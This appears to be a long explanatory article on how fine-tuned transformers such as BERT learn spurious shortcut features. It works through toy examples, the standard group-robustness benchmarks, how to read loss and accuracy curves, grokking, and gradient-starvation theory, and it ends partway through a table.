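# How fine-tuned transformers overfit to spurious correlations during training

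## What overfitting to a spurious correlation means

Overfitting to a spurious correlation happens when a classifier learns a pattern that predicts the label in its training data but fails elsewhere. A model that flags abusive comments may rely on the mention of a religion, because abusive comments in its training data mention religions more often than civil ones do. Further training keeps improving the model's fit to the training examples, but its accuracy can stay low or fall on comments where the pattern doesn't hold. Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, can overfit in this way during fine-tuning, when a developer trains a general-purpose model further on a smaller labelled dataset for one task.

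### How fine-tuning works

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a vector, which each layer revises based on the surrounding tokens. Pretraining sets the weights, the adjustable numbers in those layers, before fine-tuning begins. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained two models, with 110 million and 340 million weights, on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. They hid some of the tokens and trained the models to fill them in.

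Adding a single output layer turns BERT into a classifier. BERT's input always begins with a special marker, and the final vector at that position serves as a summary of the whole text. The new layer multiplies this vector by a matrix to produce one score per class. For the smaller model and three classes, this adds only 2,304 weights (768 × 3), but fine-tuning also adjusts the other 110 million.

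Decoder models, which predict each token from the ones before it, can also classify text by generating a label. The developer assigns each class a token from the model's vocabulary, such as "true" or "false", and trains the model to produce the right one after the text, as *On the Potential of Large Language Models to Solve Semantics-Aware Process Mining* (2025) describes. *VRLLM* (2026) uses the tokens 0 and 1 and counts only the error on that last token. It also freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. On multiple-choice tasks, *Punching Above Their Weight* (Sood and Savelka, 2026) found that an output layer beat label tokens by 2 to 3% in accuracy in models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, with no significant difference above 3 billion.

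Both routes minimise cross-entropy. For $N$ training examples, with $z_{i,k}$ the score of class $k$ on example $i$ and $y_i$ the correct label, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(z_{i,y_i})}{\sum_k \exp(z_{i,k})}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. An example adds 0.01 to the sum when that probability is 0.99, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. A confident mistake therefore adds far more to the loss than a hesitant one, but both lower accuracy by the same amount, so on unseen data one measure can improve while the other gets worse. The loss also never quite reaches zero, so training keeps changing the weights even after every training prediction is correct.

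Training goes through the data in small batches (32 examples each for BERT) and after each batch moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. Devlin and colleagues used three epochs for their standard language tasks. Researchers studying spurious correlations often train for much longer to see what happens once the model fits its training data completely.

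The formula does not account for why a label is correct, so any property of the text that raises the probability of the right label lowers the loss.

### Core features, shortcut features and groups

A core feature is a property of the input that determines the correct label wherever the model is used. In a toxic comment, for example, the core feature is the insult. A spurious feature, or shortcut feature, predicts the label in the training data but not in general. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a feature that predicts the label without being causally related to it.

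The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is a property of the data, from a shortcut, which exists only once a model bases its decisions on that correlation. It also separates correlations that exist in the world, such as water birds spending more time near water, from those introduced by data collection, as when every photograph of a water bird carries one photographer's signature. Cleaner sampling would remove the correlation with the signature but not the one with water. Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the task, since for a model meant to recognise habitats, the water would be the core feature and the bird would be spurious.

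To measure reliance on a shortcut, researchers group examples by label and by whether the shortcut feature is present. With two labels, this gives four groups. In the majority groups the shortcut agrees with the label, and in the minority groups it does not. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest test accuracy among the groups. It exposes errors that average accuracy can hide, since a model can get every example wrong in a group that makes up 1% of the data and still have an average accuracy of 99%.

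### Two kinds of failure on new data

In ordinary overfitting, a model fits noise, the accidental details of its training examples. It does well on those examples and worse on new ones of the same kind, so a developer can detect the problem by testing on randomly held-out data. That test doesn't reveal reliance on a spurious correlation, because the held-out examples contain the same correlation.

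In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures arranged the same way but no better than chance once the positions changed, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original arrangement, since the moons were smaller. Shape, location and pixel count all give the right answer on pictures arranged this way, so testing on such pictures can't show which rule a network has learned. The paper defines overfitting features as those that fail on new data from the training distribution, and shortcut features as those that work on such data but fail on data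 that differ systematically.

A model can overfit and rely on a spurious correlation in the same training run, so the phrase "overfitting to a spurious correlation" makes sense even though that taxonomy makes it seem contradictory. A small example with round numbers shows how both can happen.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a toxicity classifier on 1,000 comments, half toxic and half civil. Of the 500 toxic comments, 475 mention an identity group, such as a religious group, while only 25 of the 500 civil comments do. The rule "comments that mention a group are toxic and all others are civil" is right on 950 comments and wrong on 50. We can then compare three idealised models. The first uses only this rule, the second uses the rule but has also memorised the 50 exceptions, and the third recognises abuse.

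| Model | Training accuracy | Ordinary held-out accuracy | Accuracy on a balanced set | Accuracy on unseen minority examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut only | 95% | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Shortcut, with the 50 memorised | 100% | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Core feature | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ordinary held-out data have the same 95-to-5 mix as the training set. In the balanced set the shortcut is right half the time, so it carries no information. Memorisation here means fitting a comment through details unique to it, such as an odd turn of phrase, which doesn't help the model classify a new civil comment about a religion. Memorisation raises training accuracy by five points and leaves the other figures in the table unchanged.

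A model that has learned the shortcut would go on to memorise the exceptions because doing so lowers its training loss. With only the shortcut, the model does best by giving 95% probability to the label the shortcut indicates. Its average loss is then about 0.20, and the 50 exceptions account for three quarters of that. To get much lower, the model has to fit the exceptions, and memorising them lowers the loss as effectively as learning the core feature would.

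A developer who looks only at the first two columns sees 100% and 95% and may take the gap for mild ordinary overfitting. In a sense it is, because the memorised model has overfitted in the usual way, but the loss in accuracy is entirely on the minority examples, where the shortcut doesn't give the correct answer.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found a less pure form of this pattern in real models on three datasets. They fine-tuned pretrained models until accuracy reached at least 99.9% on every training group, including minority groups. Average test accuracy was 97.3% on bird photographs, 94.8% on celebrity faces and 82.5% on pairs of sentences, but worst-group test accuracy was 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7%, respectively. The models fitted the rare training examples almost perfectly but still failed on many new examples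 from the same groups. Because these scores are far above zero, the models must have learned something of the core feature. Models can rely completely on a shortcut and have zero accuracy on the groups where it fails, but Izmailov and colleagues describe this as the extreme case.

### The four standard benchmarks

Those three datasets and a collection of online comments recur throughout this field. The group sizes and class ratios below come from *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024).

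| Benchmark | Task | Shortcut feature | Smallest training group | Class ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land bird or water bird, from a photograph | Land or water in the background | Water birds on land: 56 of 4,795 | 3.31 : 1 |
| CelebA | Blond or not, from a photograph of a face | Gender | Blond men: 1,387 of 162,770 | 5.71 : 1 |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not, from an online comment | Mention of a gender, LGBT people, a race or a religion | Toxic comments without such a mention: 12,731 of 269,038 | 7.85 : 1 |
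| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or neither | A negation word in the second sentence | Entailments with a negation: 1,521 of 206,175 | Balanced |

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, about 95% of each type of bird appears against the matching scenery. This is very close to the worked example, since the shortcut works for 4,555 of the 4,795 pictures. The researchers split each type evenly between land and water in the test set to have enough rare cases to measure. Reported averages usually weight the groups by their training proportions, so a figure such as 97.3% describes accuracy on new pictures with the same mix as the training set, even though the test set is balanced.

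In the other three benchmarks, the shortcut is much weaker. In CivilComments, 16% of the comments that mention an identity group are toxic, against 8% of the rest. A mention doubles the risk, but a model with no other information would still be right most often by calling every comment civil. In CelebA, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so gender alone never makes "blond" the better guess. In MultiNLI, 76% of the training pairs with a negation word are contradictions, but only about 7% of pairs contain one. In these datasets, the shortcut shifts the model's probabilities and causes errors in combination with whatever else the model has learned.

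Unequal class sizes also lower accuracy on blond men, because a classifier that leans towards the common class will do badly on blond people in general. Developers often correct for this by making the classes count equally in training, but LaBonte and colleagues found that some ways of doing so make worst-group accuracy collapse late in a run.

Much of the published work on Waterbirds and CelebA uses convolutional networks, an older design for images, while work on the two text benchmarks usually uses BERT, a transformer. The text results are therefore more direct evidence about transformers, although LaBonte and colleagues also fine-tuned an image transformer and saw broadly the same effects of class balancing.

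### Where the idea comes from

The MultiNLI shortcut came from how crowd workers wrote the examples. To build datasets for natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), researchers showed workers a sentence and asked them to write a second one that was definitely true, possibly true or definitely false given the first. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the second sentences alone. Without the first sentences, it could not judge whether one followed from the other, but it still labelled 67% of the SNLI dataset and about 53% of MultiNLI correctly. Always guessing the most common class would have scored about 35%. Many workers had taken the shortcut of adding a negation to write a contradiction, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became strong clues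 to that label.

Gururangan and colleagues then split the test data into an easy part, which their classifier got right, and a hard part, which it got wrong. The best of three leading models of the time scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. Some of that gap may come from examples that are difficult for other reasons, since the hard part includes everything that one classifier got wrong.

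*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers can also guess labels from the second sentence alone when a language model, rather than a crowd worker, wrote it.

Other fields had meanwhile found similar failures and given them other names. Psychologists speak of unintended cue learning and of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand questions but relied on the questioner's face. In medical imaging, a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and did poorly on scans from new hospitals. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues grouped these cases as "shortcut learning", the term most later work uses.

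### When a correlation does not become a shortcut

Not every spurious correlation becomes a shortcut. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) trained an image network on pairs of vertically stacked pictures. The bottom picture was the core feature, and the top one was a spurious feature that matched the label perfectly in training. To see which picture the network relied on, they blanked the top half at test time.

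With clothing at the bottom and handwritten digits on top, accuracy fell to 50.8%, no better than chance, because the network had learned the digits and ignored the clothing. With photographs of aeroplanes and cars on top of the same clothing, accuracy stayed at 98.9%. Both spurious features were perfect predictors, but the digits were easier for the network to classify than the clothing, and the photographs were harder. Murali and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of layers the network needs before its classification of a picture settles. Accuracy on ordinary held-out data did not reveal the problem, and was slightly higher for the network that had learned the digits (99.95%) than for the one that had not (99.12%).

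Murali and colleagues conclude that a spurious feature does harm only when it is easier to learn than the core feature. This is probably too strong, because *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* cites work in which models adopted shortcuts that were not inherently easier to learn. It also notes that models tend to adopt shortcuts when the core feature is noisier than the spurious one. How hard a feature is to learn depends on the model as well as the data. In another example from Murali and colleagues, the corner in which a white patch appears reveals whether a digit is odd or even. A network that registers position learns to use the patch, but a network whose design discards position cannot.

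## Reading training loss and held-out accuracy together

To check whether a model is starting to rely on a shortcut, a developer can save copies of it during training, called checkpoints, and test each one on unseen examples. Suppose 95% of the data belong to the majority groups, where the shortcut agrees with the label. Checkpoint B was saved later than checkpoint A and has a lower training loss.

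| Accuracy on unseen examples | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 92% | 98% |
| Minority | 70% | 40% |
| Ordinary held-out (95% majority) | 90.9% | 95.1% |
| Balanced (half majority, half minority) | 81% | 69% |

B's overall held-out accuracy is 4.2 points higher than A's. Out of 1,000 ordinary held-out examples, B gets 57 more of the 950 majority examples right than A, but 15 fewer of the 50 minority examples. A one-point change in majority accuracy affects overall accuracy 19 times as much as a one-point change in minority accuracy, so a small gain on the majority can hide a large loss on the minority.

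*Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) proves that training a two-layer network can produce a model close to the shortcut-only one in the earlier worked example. After a certain number of updates, the network's ordinary test accuracy equals the proportion of examples on which the shortcut gives the correct label. A model that has learned only the shortcut therefore scores higher when the shortcut is stronger.

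### Which curves to record

The training program already computes training loss for every batch, so recording it takes no extra computation. Batch figures are noisy, however, because in a batch of 32 examples a single prediction moves accuracy by three percentage points. Evaluating the same few hundred training examples at every checkpoint gives a steadier curve, and splitting that curve by group makes it more informative. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) split training loss by group for BERT on MultiNLI, where the minority examples were sentence pairs whose shared words wrongly suggest that one follows from the other. Training loss fell more slowly on these pairs than on average and took more than 15 epochs to get close to zero. When minority examples are rare, average training loss can look nearly converged while the model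 is still fitting them.

The developer also needs two kinds of held-out data, an ordinary set and a shifted set in which the shortcut is absent, balanced or reversed. Removing the shortcut may make the inputs look unfamiliar, which can lower accuracy for other reasons. Average accuracy on a balanced set can hide reliance on the shortcut, since a score of 69% could come from 98% on the majority and 40% on the minority, or from 69% on both. A reversed set gives the clearest sign of reliance, because a model that follows the shortcut will do worse than chance. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), a small vision transformer learned to name one of four shapes in pictures where the texture usually matched the shape. It got every matching picture right but only 3.8% of those where texture and shape conflicted, while guessing would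 have scored about 25%. On the conflicting pictures, 93.7% of its answers followed the texture, so most of its errors came from the shortcut.

Accuracy curves for small minority groups are noisy. With 50 minority examples and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 6.5 points. The 30-point fall between A and B is too large to be sampling noise, but a five-point dip between neighbouring checkpoints could easily be noise.

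Comparing accuracy on minority examples from the training set with accuracy on unseen minority examples helps distinguish three changes that people often group together as overfitting.

| Change in the model | Accuracy on minority training examples | Accuracy on unseen minority examples | Loss on unseen minority examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| It relies more on the shortcut | Falls | Falls | Rises |
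| It memorises the exceptions | Rises | Little change | Little change |
| It grows more confident in the same predictions | No change | No change | Rises if enough of them are wrong |

Real runs combine these changes. Between A and B, for example, the model could memorise every minority example in the training set while making more mistakes on new ones. Any of the three changes can lower the average training loss, so that curve alone doesn't show which ones occurred.

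### How loss can rise while accuracy stays the same

A model predicts the class with the highest score, but its loss also depends on how far apart the scores are. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?*, separate the two effects exactly. They write the scores for example $i$, also known as logits, as

$$z_i = \gamma\,\hat{z}_i,$$

where $\gamma$ is one positive number for the whole model, such as the typical size of its scores on a fixed set of examples. They call $\gamma$ the scale, and the relative scores $\hat{z}_i$ give the direction. Multiplying every score by the same positive number never changes which is highest, so accuracy depends on direction alone.

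The mean loss $R$ on any set of $n$ examples changes at the rate

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i}(p_i - e_{y_i})^{\top}\frac{d\hat{z}_i}{dt} \;-\; \frac{d\gamma}{dt}\,\Omega, \qquad \Omega = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\Big(\hat{z}_{i,y_i} - \sum_k p_{i,k}\,\hat{z}_{i,k}\Big).$$

Here $p_{i,k}$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$, and $e_{y_i}$ is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The part containing $d\hat{z}_i/dt$ is the effect of changing direction, and the part containing $d\gamma/dt$ is the effect of growing scale. The bracket in $\Omega$ is the correct class's score minus the probability-weighted average score. It is never negative for a correct prediction, so increasing the scale doesn't raise the loss there. For a wrong prediction, it is negative once the scale is large enough (at any scale with two classes), so increasing the scale further raises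 the loss.

A numerical example is easier with margins. The margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label, and it is negative when the prediction is wrong. With two classes, an example of margin $m$ has a loss of $\log(1+e^{-m})$. Take two held-out examples with margins of +2 and −0.5:

| | Loss at margin +2 | Loss at margin −0.5 | Mean loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
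| Original scores | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 50% |
| Scores multiplied by 4 | 0.0003 | 2.13 | 1.06 | 50% |

The mean loss nearly doubles although neither prediction changes. This is because the loss on the correct prediction could fall by at most 0.13, while the loss on a wrong prediction has no upper limit.

Once the model classifies every training example correctly, it can always lower its training loss by multiplying all its scores by the same factor greater than one. Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, on data a model can fit perfectly, the scores keep growing while the ratios between them settle. Training loss can then fall and held-out loss rise even though the model's predicted labels stay the same.

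Held-out loss and accuracy can also fall together, so a falling loss doesn't guarantee that the model is making fewer mistakes. If two held-out examples start with margins of −3 and +0.1 and move to −0.5 and −0.1, the mean loss drops from 1.85 to 0.86 while accuracy drops from 50% to zero.

Minority examples are often the ones a model gets wrong, so greater confidence alone can raise their loss. If their loss rises while their accuracy stays at 40%, the model may have become more confident without relying more on the shortcut. A developer can check by dividing the scores at each checkpoint by the constant that gives the lowest loss on those examples. This removes the effect of scale, so any remaining rise comes from a change in direction.

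Confidence can have a large effect on loss. In one of the paper's runs, RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, was trained to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It finished with 100% training accuracy and a training loss of 0.0002. On the validation set, the paper's held-out data, its accuracy was 71% but its loss was 1.76. Giving each answer a probability of 50% would have produced a loss of only 0.69. If nearly all the validation loss came from the 29% of answers that were wrong, the model typically gave the correct label a probability of about 0.2% in those cases. Li and colleagues didn't measure direction and scale separately along their real runs, so we don't know how much each contributed to the rise in loss.

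### What a widening gap shows

Li and colleagues mainly studied the gap between training and validation accuracy. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, DeBERTa and Qwen3-1.7B on six language tasks, including yes-or-no questions, sentiment and paraphrase detection. They ran each combination of model and task five times for ten epochs, for a total of 90 runs. The average gap grew from 12.4 percentage points near epoch 2 to 16.7 at epoch 10.

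The gap between training and held-out accuracy can widen without held-out accuracy falling. If training accuracy rises from 92% to 98% and validation accuracy from 80% to 82%, the gap grows from 12 points to 16 even though both improved. The paper sets out to explain this milder pattern, in which training accuracy keeps rising after validation accuracy has levelled off.

The explanation is that early updates exploit structure that many examples share, while later ones rely on details that only a few examples have and that help less on new data. To test it, the researchers chose 128 training examples for each language task and calculated the gradient of each one's loss at every checkpoint. For each weight they monitored, the gradient $g_i$ gives the effect of a small change in that weight on the loss of example $i$. They took absolute values, divided by their sum, and measured how much the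 results differed between examples:

$$q_i = \frac{|g_i|}{\lVert g_i\rVert_1}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert q_i - \bar{q}\rVert_2^2.$$

The dispersion $D$ is zero when every example is sensitive to the same weights in the same proportions, and it grows as examples come to depend on different weights. In two-class tasks, dividing by the sum also cancels the factor that shrinks an example's gradient as the model becomes more confident. The researchers computed a second version that compares only examples with the same label, to rule out that $D$ merely tracks the classes moving apart.

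Both measures correlated positively with the accuracy gap in all 90 runs, and the average correlation for $D$ was 0.84. Much of this correlation could arise because the measures and the gap both tend to grow during training. After the researchers removed a straight-line trend, the correlation stayed positive in 89 runs and averaged 0.77. After they removed a logarithmic trend, which also allows for curves that level off, it was positive in 79 runs and averaged 0.44. The raw correlation averaged 0.41 in 20 runs with an image network. The researchers had chosen how many layers to monitor by looking for the strongest association in short preliminary runs on one of the six tasks. The association seems real, but these runs alone can't show that dispersion causes the gap.

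For more direct evidence, the researchers constructed a dataset in which each example combined a pattern common to its class, patterns common to large, medium and small subsets, and a private feature that no other example had. Raising the private share from 30% to 50% and then 70% widened the final gap from 18.5 points to 33.1 and then 52.7, while training accuracy approached 100% in every case. The gap widens partly by construction, since a feature that belongs to one training example can't help on a validation example.

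On the same dataset, validation accuracy improved even as validation loss got worse. The loss reached its minimum between epochs 6 and 11. By epoch 25, average validation loss had risen from 0.90 to 2.56, while average validation accuracy had risen from 58.7% to 64.3%. In one run, accuracy rose from 58.7% to 77.7% while the loss almost tripled, so stopping at the lowest validation loss would have given up 19 points of accuracy.

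In a further experiment on this dataset, the researchers replaced the size of each example's gradient with the batch average, weight by weight. Doing this from the start changed the gap between training and validation accuracy by a median of only half a point. Starting once training accuracy had reached 87.5% shrank the gap by a median of 11.8 points, which supports the idea that differences between examples matter more late in training. In five follow-up runs, however, the gap shrank by an average of 4.5 points only because training accuracy fell more (5.4 points) than validation accuracy (1.0 points).

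None of these experiments tested a shifted set, and a shortcut does not fit neatly into the paper's account. Most examples share the shortcut and it helps on ordinary validation data, so learning it is more like the early, shared kind of learning. Memorising the exceptions is closer to the late, narrow kind. A growing gap between training and ordinary held-out accuracy may therefore be a sign of memorisation but not of the shortcut. For example, training accuracy could rise from 92% at checkpoint A to 96% at B while the gap narrows from 1.1 points to 0.9 and minority accuracy falls by 30 points.

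### Shapes of the shifted-accuracy curve

While training loss falls, accuracy on shifted data can follow several courses:

- It can stay low throughout, because the model picks up the shortcut in its first updates and never learns much of the core feature.
- It can rise and then fall. What the model learns early helps on every group, but later training favours the shortcut. Checkpoints A and B lie on the falling part of such a curve, and the late collapses that LaBonte and colleagues found with some forms of class balancing have the same shape.
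- It can rise to a plateau below ordinary held-out accuracy and stay there.
- It can rise late. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, BERT's average accuracy on MultiNLI stopped improving around epoch 5, but its accuracy on the minority examples kept rising until about epoch 10.

Only a curve that rises and then falls shows that the model lost accuracy during training. The final score alone doesn't show whether accuracy fell or plateaued, since a model that ends at 60% worst-group accuracy may have been at 60% for most of the run or may have dropped from 80%.

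The shape of the learning curve also varies between runs on the same data. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, tried to predict a collapse from training signals alone. Across random seeds, one small image network's accuracy on shifted data collapsed late in some runs, fell below its accuracy on ordinary data early in others, and never fell behind in a few. A single learning curve is therefore weak evidence about a dataset or training method, even when the curve is smooth.

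### Why one stretch of a curve does not predict the next

Held-out accuracy may still rise from a low plateau or fall from a high one later in training. In grokking, the best-known example of a late rise, a model fits its training data perfectly but does poorly on test data until much later, when its test accuracy jumps. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), a transformer learned to infer new facts by combining known ones. It took about 14,000 updates to exceed 99% accuracy on its training data, and up to that point its accuracy on unseen examples of the same kind never exceeded 9.2%. Training for around 50 times as long brought accuracy on those unseen examples close to 100%. Accuracy remained at zero on a second test set from a different distribution, so a late rise on ordinary held-out data doesn't imply one on shifted data.

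Accuracy on shifted data can also rise much later than ordinary held-out accuracy, after the latter has levelled off. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) calls this "structural grokking". The training sentences in that paper fit both a rule based on grammatical structure and a simpler one that ignores it, but only the grammatical rule works on the shifted test. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) distinguishes this from classic grokking, where a model moves from memorising examples to a rule that works on the same distribution. Structural grokking is closer to a model abandoning a shortcut, because the model replaces one rule that already works on that distribution with another that works more widely.

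High test accuracy can also disappear late in training. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, continued training a small network on handwritten digits for about ten million updates. Test accuracy peaked at around one million updates and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the fall. An earlier study, *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), examined whether activation sparsity, which measures how many of the network's units are inactive, could give warning of a collapse. The same dip in sparsity appeared near peak accuracy in a run that later collapsed and in a run with weight decay that levelled off, so a developer couldn't use it to predict which would happen.

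Double descent is a related pattern in which test error falls, rises and then falls again. The original version appears as models get larger, but a similar curve can appear as one model trains for longer. Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026), in *The Accuracy Well*, found an even sharper reversal in networks that start with very small weights. Accuracy climbs early while the loss barely moves, drops to its lowest point around when the loss starts to fall noticeably, and recovers much later. For one simple task, they prove that, in the limit, accuracy can rise to 100%, fall to zero and return to 100%.

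These warnings about how far to extrapolate a curve don't describe a typical fine-tuning run. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that grokking occurs mostly on small algorithmic datasets and that attempts to reproduce the standard form in realistic settings have failed. They also note that suitable regularisation, including early stopping, should eliminate double descent, and that it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size. The reversals that Gusev and colleagues describe fade as the initial weights get larger, and fine-tuning starts from weights that pretraining has already built up. BERT's late improvement on minority examples took about five extra epochs, far less than the fifty-fold extension needed for grokking, but a developer who stopped training when average accuracy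 levelled off would still have missed it.

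## Theory of why shortcuts are learned first and what follows

A classifier with only two weights can learn a shortcut immediately and then take hundreds of updates to recover from it. The arithmetic is short enough to do by hand, and most of the published theory adds complications to this case.

### Two features by hand

Suppose every example has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1, and two features. The shortcut feature $x_s$ has size 1 and agrees with the label 95% of the time. The core feature $x_c$ has size 0.2 and always agrees, so $x_c = 0.2y$. The model is a logistic regression, which is what remains of a neural classifier if we keep only its output layer. It computes $w_s x_s + w_c x_c$ and predicts the sign of the result. Multiplying that score by the label gives the margin, which takes one value on the majority and another on the minority:

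$$m_{\text{maj}} = w_s + 0.2\,w_c, \qquad m_{\text{min}} = -w_s + 0.2\,w_c.$$

The training loss is $0.95\log(1+e^{-m_{\text{maj}}}) + 0.05\log(1+e^{-m_{\text{min}}})$. Let $r = 1/(1+e^{m})$ be the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. With a step size of 1, each update of gradient descent changes the weights by

$$\Delta w_s = 0.95\,r_{\text{maj}} - 0.05\,r_{\text{min}}, \qquad \Delta w_c = 0.2\,(0.95\,r_{\text{maj}} + 0.05\,r_{\text{min}}).$$

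At zero weights, both values of $r$ are 0.5, so the changes are 0.45 for the shortcut and 0.10 for the core feature. After one update, the margin is 0.45 + 0.02 = +0.47 on the majority and −0.45 + 0.02 = −0.43 on the minority. The average loss drops from 0.69 to 0.51, but the loss on minority examples rises from 0.69 to 0.93.

The shortcut's size matters more here than its reliability. A feature's size affects the margin twice, once through the gradient and again when the model multiplies the weight by the feature, so a feature five times as large moves the margin 25 times as fast. If both features had size 1, the minority margin would be +0.05 after the first update and would stay positive.

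Continuing the calculation gives roughly the following course:

| Updates | Shortcut weight | Core weight | Minority margin | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | −0.43 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.5 | −1.8 | 0.22 |
| 40 | 2.6 | 1.2 | −2.4 | 0.18 |
| 600 | 1.8 | 9 | 0 | 0.06 |

The model misclassifies every minority example for about 600 updates, then classifies them all correctly. The training loss falls throughout, with no break when the predictions change.

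Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, on data a linear model can classify perfectly, gradient descent on the logistic loss slowly turns the weights towards the maximum-margin solution. This is the direction that makes the smallest margin on any training example as large as possible for weights of a given length. In the two-feature model the smallest margin is $0.2\,w_c - |w_s|$, so any weight on the shortcut reduces it. The maximum-margin solution therefore puts all its weight on the core feature.

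### Gradient starvation

The gradient on the core weight drops from 0.10 to 0.02 over the first 40 updates, although the model has hardly begun to use the core feature. Each example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to $r$. For a majority example, $r$ falls from 0.5 to about 0.05 because the shortcut already classifies it correctly, so 95% of the data ends up with little influence on the core weight. Each minority example still contributes almost as much as it can, but these examples make up only 5% of the data.

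*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for a case in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) turned the idea into a definition. It considers a network so wide that training barely alters its internal features, which makes its output a linear function of its weights. The analysis splits the training data into independent directions, each with a strength $s_j$, and writes $z_j^*$ for the trained network's response to direction $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

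$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

which means that strengthening one feature leaves the trained network responding less to the other. The paper proves that this happens with cross-entropy and weight decay when two features of unequal strength are coupled, meaning that they occur in the same examples. Weight decay matters because it gives training an end point. The two-feature model above has no such penalty, so starvation only delays the core feature there. With the penalty, it leaves the core feature weaker in the finished model.

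The paper's simplest experiment used a two-layer network and points on a plane, with a curved boundary between two classes. When the researchers shifted the points slightly to open a gap of 0.1 along the horizontal axis, the network separated the classes by horizontal position and ignored vertical position. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary, but replacing weight decay with a penalty on the square of the network's outputs did. The researchers call this penalty spectral decoupling because it stops the features from interfering with each other in the linearised network.

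According to the paper, starving the weaker features can help by preventing ordinary overfitting if the test data share the strong feature.

### Why recovery is slow

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied a dataset equivalent to the two-feature one. They chose it because its maximum-margin solution ignores the shortcut, yet real classifiers trained on similar data use it. Part of their explanation is that gradient descent takes a long time to reach that solution. For linear models, they prove that the shortcut's contribution to the score, relative to the core feature's, shrinks no faster than in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time. The constant of proportionality grows with the strength of the correlation and is zero when there is no correlation.

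The two-feature model has the same slow decay. Its shortcut weight peaks near 2.7 and then settles at $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 19 \approx 1.47$, while the core weight keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of updates. After a million updates, the shortcut still contributes about 15% as much to the score as the core feature. The early updates build up the shortcut while gradients are large, and the gradients have become very small by the time the minority examples could correct it.

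Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect a statistical skew. To test it, they took a set of images in which the shortcut was right as often as it was wrong, then duplicated the images where it was right until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication adds no new points, so it leaves the maximum-margin solution unchanged. Networks trained on the duplicated set still relied more on the shortcut, for handwritten digits and for small colour photographs. The imbalance therefore does harm by changing the course of training, as well as by changing the solution that training converges to.

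### Why recovery may never come

The two-feature model has to learn the core feature because it has no other way to fit the minority examples, but a large network can memorise them instead. We can model this by giving every example a private feature of size 1, whose weight affects only that example's score.

With 100 training examples, five of them exceptions, we can compare two ways of giving every example a margin of at least 1. The core feature alone needs a weight of 5, which costs 25 if we measure cost by the sum of squared weights. The shortcut needs a weight of only 1 to handle the majority. It then leaves each exception at −1, and a private weight of 2 brings that up to +1, so the total cost is 1 + 5 × 4 = 21. Memorising is cheaper. The maximum-margin solution is the cheapest of all, with a cost of about 11, and it mixes the two:

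| Contribution to the margin | 100 examples, 5 exceptions | 1,000 examples, 50 exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut (added for majority, subtracted for minority) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Core feature | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Private feature of a minority training example | 1.06 | 0.22 |
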